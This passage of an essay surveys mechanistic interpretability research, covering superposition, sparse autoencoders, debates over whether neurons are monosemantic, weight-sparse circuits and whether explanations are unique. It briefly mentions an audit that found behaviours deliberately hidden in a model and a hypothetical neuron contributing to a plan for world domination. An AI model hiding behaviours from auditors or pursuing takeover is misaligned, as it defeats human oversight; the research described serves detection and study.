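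A mental model depends on this kind of simplification, which turns each room into a single chunk. Without the wall, we would have to keep track of all four numbers. In a system of 20 parts that all interact strongly, we would have to keep track of 190 pairs. Simon suspected that complex systems that don't divide into parts this way may largely escape our understanding.

The watchmaker story gives little reason to expect separable parts in neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights at once instead of finishing one part before starting another. In a transformer, every layer also adds its results to the same list of numbers for each token, and any later layer can use them. Still, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Daniel Filan and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of grouping. Trained networks typically divided into groups of neurons, with strong connections inside each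 group and weak connections outside it, more cleanly than networks with random weights did. Random weights are a weak comparison, though, and a network can divide more cleanly than that without having parts that anyone could study alone.

### Looking for the parts of a known machine

A system can also have clear parts that researchers fail to find. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Its engineers designed it as a hierarchy in which 3,510 transistors form logic gates, the gates form units such as adders and registers (which store numbers), and these units form larger ones that do arithmetic or control the rest. A simulation let Jonas and Kording read every transistor at every moment, much as interpretability researchers can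 read every activation. They studied the chip's behaviour as it ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong belongs to a circuit for some simple operation that the other two games didn't need. A neuroscientist might call it a Donkey Kong transistor, but this would be a mistake because the game is in the program, not the chip.

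Other methods went wrong in similar ways. Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors seemed tuned to particular brightnesses, as brain cells can be, though no transistor has that job. When they compressed the whole chip's activity into a few patterns, some matched real signals, such as the clock, but the patterns did not reveal the chip's hierarchy.

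"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" measured how removing transistors affected video games, which caused much of its trouble. The chip's parts carry out instructions, and every game mixes many kinds of instruction. Short programs with one instruction each would have given the experimenters a better chance. The study is therefore a warning about interpreting ablations in neural networks. A component whose removal breaks one task may not be for that task, and failing to find parts doesn't show that there are none. The study gives no reason to think that a network has a hidden hierarchy, since the chip had one only because engineers designed it that way. But researchers can test their methods on a system whose parts they know before trusting the results on a network.

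### Five concepts on two neurons

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features through a smaller number of neurons and then rebuild the list. When the features were rare enough, a network with two neurons could store five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon:

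| Concept | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| House | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Boat | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, the network multiplies the activations by that concept's pair of numbers, adds the products and subtracts a threshold of 0.31. If the result is zero or less, the concept counts as absent. When the text mentions only a dog, "dog" scores 0.69 and the other four concepts score zero or less. Dogs, apples and boats all activate neuron 1, which makes it polysemantic, but the network can still tell them apart.

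The network can go wrong when two concepts appear together. For example, "dog" and "heart" add up to activations of 0.19 and 0.59. Both concepts then fall below the threshold while "apple" scores 0.31, so the network registers an apple that isn't there. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* warns of this confusion. But if each concept independently appears in 1% of texts, only about one text in 1,000 contains two or more of them, so the network can represent three extra concepts while making few mistakes. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely overlap.

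*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity researchers observe. A network could store just two concepts on two neurons, as directions at 45° and 135°. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though the network would have no more concepts than neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It turns a model's activations $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$ and rebuilds the activations from them:

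$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises a high total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero on any one input. In the example, a successful autoencoder would have five features, one per corner, and turn the activations 1.00 and 0.00 into "dog" alone. In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and found thousands of features, many of which seemed easy to describe.

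### What the autoencoders miss

The activations that an autoencoder rebuilds never match the originals exactly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation made up of those features would have described the weaker model.

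In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) studied the error left when sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error, and could predict its size even better, so the error is not just random noise that would be harmless to ignore. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones. The part of the error that the linear function could not predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest, so adding more features may not remove it.

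Part of the problem may be that some concepts are not separate directions. In language models, the days of the week form a circle, and so do the months. In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire collects many such cases, including smooth surfaces for colours. An autoencoder can describe a circle with a feature for each stretch of it, but a reader given that list of unconnected features may never notice the circle. The short explanation of the network that adds by turning would have been hard to find in such a list.

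Descriptions of features can also succeed for the wrong reason. To check for this, researchers need a null model, a control system known to lack the structure they are looking for. One study trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described each feature, and the feature was scored by how well the model could use that description to identify the texts that activated it. On average, features from the random-weight transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones.

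A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still receives real text and turns different words into different numbers. A feature that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe, whether or not the network uses it. Text may already contain many rare, overlapping features, and a random network may largely preserve them. The study did find features in trained models that clearly came from learned computation, so its result doesn't discredit every feature. But a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found the parts of a computation.

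Autoencoder features were also disappointing on closer inspection. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no visible connection, and different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) report that nobody had quantitatively compared how cleanly autoencoders and neurons separate concepts, although researchers assumed autoencoders were better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. If neurons work as well as autoencoder features, researchers can skip the autoencoder and avoid the errors it introduces.

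### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further. He had co-written the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he now argues that he and others misread the neuron. On his reading, it detects a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. It also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes reduce its activation. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of October 30 clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share.

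A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made a similar point with a joke about entropy, which rises both when a gas gets warmer and when two different gases mix. Anyone who lacked the concept would call it polysemantic. But the items on almost any list have something in common. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that it might be detecting things made in Italy. A reader can't tell from the list whether that is an insight or an after-the-fact story like those of Kempton's informants. The V-shape reading is better than a story to the extent that it predicts responses to new pictures, and the flames and the round shapes count in its favour.

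The V shape alone would explain only one neuron, but Cammarata also has a more general idea, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, and during training it adds others that branch off from earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. In another of his examples, a neuron fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

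If superposition is right, a network short of neurons should combine unrelated things. Under recursive generalization, Cammarata expects it to keep related things together and draw coarser distinctions, for instance by using one neuron for all cars. He reports training versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and finding the coarser distinctions in the small ones. In the original network, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100%. He concludes that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of bad architecture and weak tools.

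Cammarata also returns to a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The 2020 article presented this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure the article described.

This undermines the standard examples of superposition in real networks more than it undermines superposition itself. Elhage's tiny networks do overlap unrelated features, and anyone can repeat the experiment. But those features were designed to be independent. In ordinary photographs, wheels appear with windscreens and whiskers with ears, so a network has related features to group together. Reinterpreting a few neurons can't establish whether large networks both overlap unrelated features and group related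 ones, or in what proportion.

### What counts as one job

For language models, the evidence consists mostly of audits. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity separately and calls each one a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, interpretable. Cammarata has since re-examined that model, and about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

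The 1.7% and 70% figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from examples and then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other texts. A neuron counted toward the 1.7% only if the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with its actual activations, enough to account for about half of the variance. The 2026 audits tested whether the neuron had one main meaning. A neuron could pass this test and fail the 2023 one if, for example, everything that activates it concerns ships but nobody can predict how strongly each mention will activate it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, makes the same complaint about comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, which also come from different models.

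The 90% figure depends on two choices the auditor makes. The first is how weak an activation can be before it no longer counts. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The second is what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages have one meaning or two. He acknowledges that both choices change the number and says it should serve only as a rough guide. When he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were small.

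Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and whose team took apart the addition network, found the work interesting but was not persuaded. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, several of its examples still look polysemantic, and it does little to change the overall outlook for interpretability. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. Its method breaks down the texts that activate a neuron into separate conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one version found about five meanings per neuron. Because the method separates meanings while Cammarata looks for what unites them, it could give five meanings for a neuron that Cammarata would describe as having one.

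A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. It studies what a neuron does instead of what it means. The team, which includes Cammarata, traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later ones use its output, then grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

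The researchers also tested the descriptions by using them to make predictions, a test that a plausible but wrong description is less likely to pass. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations. They could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates the neurons.

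Even at 95% accuracy, a description would produce mostly false alarms for a neuron that rarely fires strongly. If the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the error rate is the same for both kinds of passage, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real firing. The tests also favour strong activations. Disabling the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%, so Tigges and colleagues set most weak activations aside. But that figure is an average, so weak activations could still matter in the rare cases that safety researchers worry about.

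| Model and date of audit | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A description predicts activations token by token, with a correlation of at least 0.7 | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, October 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, October 2026 | One end of the neuron's range has one main job | About 90% of neuron poles |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, November 2026 | A description separates activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |

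The nearest thing to an outside check, though not a replication, is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a token's list. The paper studies what neurons add this way instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but it adds "John" both times. This supports the view that neurons are more orderly than they look, but it can't confirm the 90%, because a neuron that did two unrelated jobs on different occasions would pass the test.

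### Bigger networks and human judges

Cammarata also thinks that size helps, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, reports the largest test on people and found no such benefit in image models. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 answers, neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the task easier. Participants did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and they did worse with some of the most recent.

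This seems to conflict with the claim that later architectures are less messy than InceptionV1, but both can be true. Cammarata changed particular features of the architecture and examined the neurons himself, with better tools and years of practice. Zimmermann's participants had a few pictures per unit and no such training. They might not have seen the V in the cats and cars either. However, their answers could be marked right or wrong, whereas nobody outside the project scored Cammarata's judgements that a neuron was easy to interpret. Giving Zimmermann's task to new participants with the retrained networks would show which difference matters.

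### Readable neurons and separable parts

Even if every neuron had one clear job, the network might still be too much for anyone to follow. A 15-word description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL would come to about 4.6 million words, roughly eight times the length of *War and Peace* and far too much for anyone to work through in their head. A reader would need groups of neurons that they could treat as single items. Near-decomposability concerns whether such groups exist, which the audits of individual neurons don't measure.

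Nanda has a related worry, which Hindustan Times illustrates with a neuron that recognises pointed objects. This neuron might take part in a plan for world domination when it fires together with one that represents socks. The description "pointed objects" would be correct but would give no warning, because the danger would be in the combination. In a more ordinary case, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone tracing the fact can understand what each neuron represents but still has to work out how their contributions add up.

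Understanding a system part by part is harder in new situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises both Goodfire pieces but notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Auditors describe neurons from the texts that activate them, so the descriptions won't include a combination that never occurs in those texts.

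Readable neurons can be useful even without a complete understanding of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. These generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' outputs to the model steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. These uses require only that a few neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest, so a person doesn't have to keep the rest of the network in mind.

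Cammarata hopes that explaining some neurons will make others easier to explain. In his view, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as each answer in a crossword limits the answers that cross it. Even if he is right, a person still couldn't hold the explanations of 307,200 neurons in mind.

### Building the parts in

Engineers can also train a network so that its parts interact less. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others. For a given task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do the task, then studied what remained.

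One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it.
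3. The output weights turn the copied signal into the matching mark.

A person can hold this in mind and use it to predict what will happen when a neuron fails. If the second neuron failed, the model could still predict that a closing quotation mark was needed, but not which kind. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

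Gao and colleagues estimated that a weight-sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability, partly because current chips handle scattered weights badly. Making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An explanation of a sparse network also doesn't explain the ordinary model that people use. The researchers had some early success in linking the two by training a sparse network alongside an existing one, with connections that translate between their activations.

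Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and looks for parts in its weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, who made the comparison with the Corolla, and his colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one pattern ($v_c$) from its input and writes one pattern ($u_c$) to its output. A second set of small networks estimates which pieces matter for a given input. Training weakens the other pieces by random amounts, penalises any resulting change in the output, and rewards using as few pieces as possible. If this works, a researcher can ignore most pieces on any one input. Unlike an autoencoder's features, the pieces have to add up to the network's own weights, so the method can't replace the network with a weaker one.

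An earlier version of the method needed a full copy of the network's weights for every part, which ruled out large models. The 2025 version needs much less memory, but Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated it on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Someone also has to group the parts afterwards, because a part that responds to one pattern and produces one pattern is usually too small for a person to recognise as a mechanism.

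## Is there one correct explanation or many?

We can divide the same network into neurons, autoencoder features or pieces of weight matrices, and each division can lead to a different explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. The two theories of the thermostat were not identifiable from fuel bills.

Having several explanations is harmless if they always make the same predictions. Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. Several explanations become a problem when they match on everything tested so far but make different predictions about an intervention or a new input, because someone who learned the wrong one will predict wrongly.

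### Thousands of readings of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests in interpretability research single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

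- Circuit first. They found every part of the network that computes XOR perfectly by itself, then every way to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. There were 85 such circuits with about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
- Algorithm first. They wrote down a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. They tested each neuron by activation patching, checking that the output changed as the formula predicts. Two formulas had 159 perfect placements between them.

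Having more than one explanation is sometimes harmless. In another XOR network, the formulas "at least one input is true, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" both succeeded. They can use the same neurons with high and low values swapped, so a neuron that means "not both" in one formula means "both" in the other, and no experiment could tell the two formulas apart.

Other readings conflict. One circuit in that network has 24 valid readings. Its second layer has two neurons, which we can call X and Y, and their activations fall into these ranges:

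| True inputs | XOR | Activation of X | Activation of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | False | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Exactly one | True | Below 0.15 | Above 0.99 |
| Both | False | Above 0.40 | Below 0.78 |

Under the "flip" reading, the output neuron reverses X and ignores Y. Under the "copy" reading, it copies Y, which counts as true only above 0.99, and ignores X. Both readings give the right answer for every input. A researcher could test them by feeding the network exactly one true input and setting Y to the value it has when both inputs are true. The output should stay true under "flip" and become false under "copy", so the result would refute at least one of them.

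Only the algorithm-first tests included such experiments. They still left 159 placements, partly because they changed only the neurons named in an explanation. In the second XOR network, two neurons could each stand for "at least one input is true", and an explanation that used one did not have to account for the other. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

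As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm-first explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. Two true-or-false inputs also allow only four cases, which is very little evidence for choosing between explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, so richer tasks may narrow the choice, though perhaps not to one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but they think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

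### The clock and the pizza

Sometimes there are several explanations because different networks do the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports this in networks trained on modular addition. Some used the rotation method described earlier, which the researchers called the clock, and others used a method they called the pizza.

Both methods turn the two numbers into angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a circle. The clock adds the angles. The pizza averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. This point lies on the line that bisects the angle between them, at a distance of $|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}|$ from the centre. Later neurons double its angle to recover $\alpha+\beta$, using the approximation

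$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The scores for a possible answer with angle $\gamma$ are then roughly

$$\text{clock: } \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The extra factor makes the pizza nearly useless when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle. In addition modulo 113, the numbers 1 and 57 are almost opposite at frequency 1, where the factor is 0.014. At frequency 2 they almost coincide and the factor is 0.9996, so a network with several frequencies can still get the sum right. Someone who knows that a network uses the pizza can predict which sums each frequency will contribute least to, a pattern that someone who wrongly believes it uses the clock would not expect.

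Training choices determined which method a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention learned the clock method, while those whose attention was forced to weight both numbers equally learned the pizza method. As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched abruptly between the two. Some networks ran several methods in parallel. So an explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers, but researchers can find out which method a network uses by looking inside it.

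The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a more abstract procedure. Whether they count as one explanation or two therefore depends on how precise the explanation must be. The abstract version covers more networks, but it leaves out the pizza's weakness when the two inputs are at opposite points on the circle.

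### Three accounts of shuffling cards

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that people can combine and undo. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another. A network trained on this second group receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Researchers published three explanations of such networks in two years.

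Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network's score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

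where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues found patterns in the weights and activations that matched these matrices, and removing the patterns damaged the network's performance.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that neurons track sets of rearrangements called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 2 to place 4. If $a$ belongs to this coset and $b$ moves the card in place 4 to place 1, then doing $a$ followed by $b$ moves the card in place 2 to place 1. The network can find the answer by combining many such facts.

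Both accounts could seem well supported by the same evidence. The simplest matrix for a rearrangement is a five-by-five grid of zeros with a 1 for each card, whose row and column give the card's old and new places. Each entry is therefore also a fact about where one card goes, so traces of the matrix in the weights fit both accounts and don't show whether the network multiplies matrices.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues compared the two explanations by turning them into compact proofs, as described earlier. They found structure that neither explanation included, such as small sets of vectors whose members only trade places with one another under the rearrangements. Using this structure, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to check every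 input. With only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee faster than by checking every input.

A proof is better evidence than another set of matching patterns, because it has to account for everything that could change the answer. It does not show that the earlier accounts were false, since an incomplete explanation can fail to support a proof even if everything in it is true. Wu and colleagues described their work as a step towards unifying those accounts, and their own explanation fell short of the 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks. The case suggests that researchers should be cautious about an explanation if their only evidence for it is that the expected patterns are present and that the network performs worse without them.

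### When every algorithm fits

The patching test that Méloux and colleagues used comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map between their states under which changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

For example, a language model is given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If the network uses this algorithm, some part of its activations should encode the value "second". A researcher can replace that part with the same part from a text in which the giver was named first, and the model should then output "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that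 produce the predicted output.

A step in the algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back. They train this translation, called an alignment map, to make the swaps succeed. Most studies allow only linear maps, in practice rotations or reflections, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

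Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- every output is still reachable from every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
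- the network does the task correctly.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, at least for swaps between activations that real inputs produce. Roughly, this is because each input produces its own pattern of activations. A complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern, compute what the algorithm would do and choose activations that lead to that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, while the network may use a quite different method.

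The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task at all. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as non-linear maps on language models with random weights, and the swaps worked 100% of the time on the task of naming the recipient. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. This seemed to show where the network did the comparison, but the difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

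Restricting the maps to linear ones makes their success somewhat informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps did well only once the model had learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Researchers may therefore miss what the network does if they keep the restriction, but can confirm almost any explanation if they drop it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps here, but say they cannot formally justify this. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

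Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When the training and test texts had no names in common, the non-linear maps failed. Random-weight networks are also a useful null model here, as they were for autoencoders. The map should count towards the length of the explanation, since a person needs it to predict what changing an activation will do. A two-step algorithm makes a poor mental model if its map is a ten-layer network.

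### Six features or nine

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem with features. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They compared autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2, and found that the features did not meet this standard.

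"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an autoencoder's features are complete and whether they can be divided. The first test added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations, so it had missed something. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information it already had. The second test trained a new autoencoder on the features of an existing one. The new autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

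The training objective helps explain why features combine. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1, using both adds 2 to the penalty on feature strength. A single "blue square" feature pointing diagonally between them adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. So the penalty pushes the autoencoder toward the combined feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

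The two sets of features can describe the activations equally well on familiar pictures, but may not on new ones. If the autoencoder's training data contained no red triangles, the six features could still be used to describe one, while the larger set might have no feature for it. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist. They advise researchers either to look for them by other methods or to try several autoencoder sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

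### Does it matter which explanation is right?

Some philosophers think researchers should not expect a single correct explanation. Williams and colleagues criticise the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists choose whether to study ecosystems, organs or molecules based on their question, without asking which level is the real one. On this view, a decomposition should be judged by how well it helps people predict and control the network, so finding more or finer features with a larger autoencoder need not be a failure.

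A dispute about alignment maps raised the same issue. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swapping part of a network's activations can change the output through a dormant pathway, one the network does not normally use. Defenders of the method replied, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both sides can be right, because an explanation based on a dormant pathway may be good enough for steering a model even though it misdescribes how the model behaves when nobody interferes.

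Pluralism is convincing when explanations answer different questions. It doesn't help with the "flip" and "copy" readings of the XOR circuit, which answer the same question at the same level of detail. They give different predictions for what happens when someone changes Y, so even a researcher who cares only about control needs to know which one is wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour has exactly one ideal explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned, which they call the ur-explanation. To support this, they adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the features it mentions pass intervention tests, they say its success would be a miracle unless it were approximately true.

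Successful predictions are much better evidence that an explanation is roughly right than that it is the only right one, because another explanation might make the same predictions. Even if only one account reproduces every activation exactly, people have to shorten it, and different choices about what to leave out can produce different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that good explanations depend partly on theoretical assumptions and on the interpreter's goals.

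*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how to choose between rival explanations. It recommends treating even the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test. An intervention may show only that a component matters, as with the Donkey Kong transistors, so the paper proposes that researchers state what job a component is supposed to have, find where rival accounts make different predictions, and intervene there.

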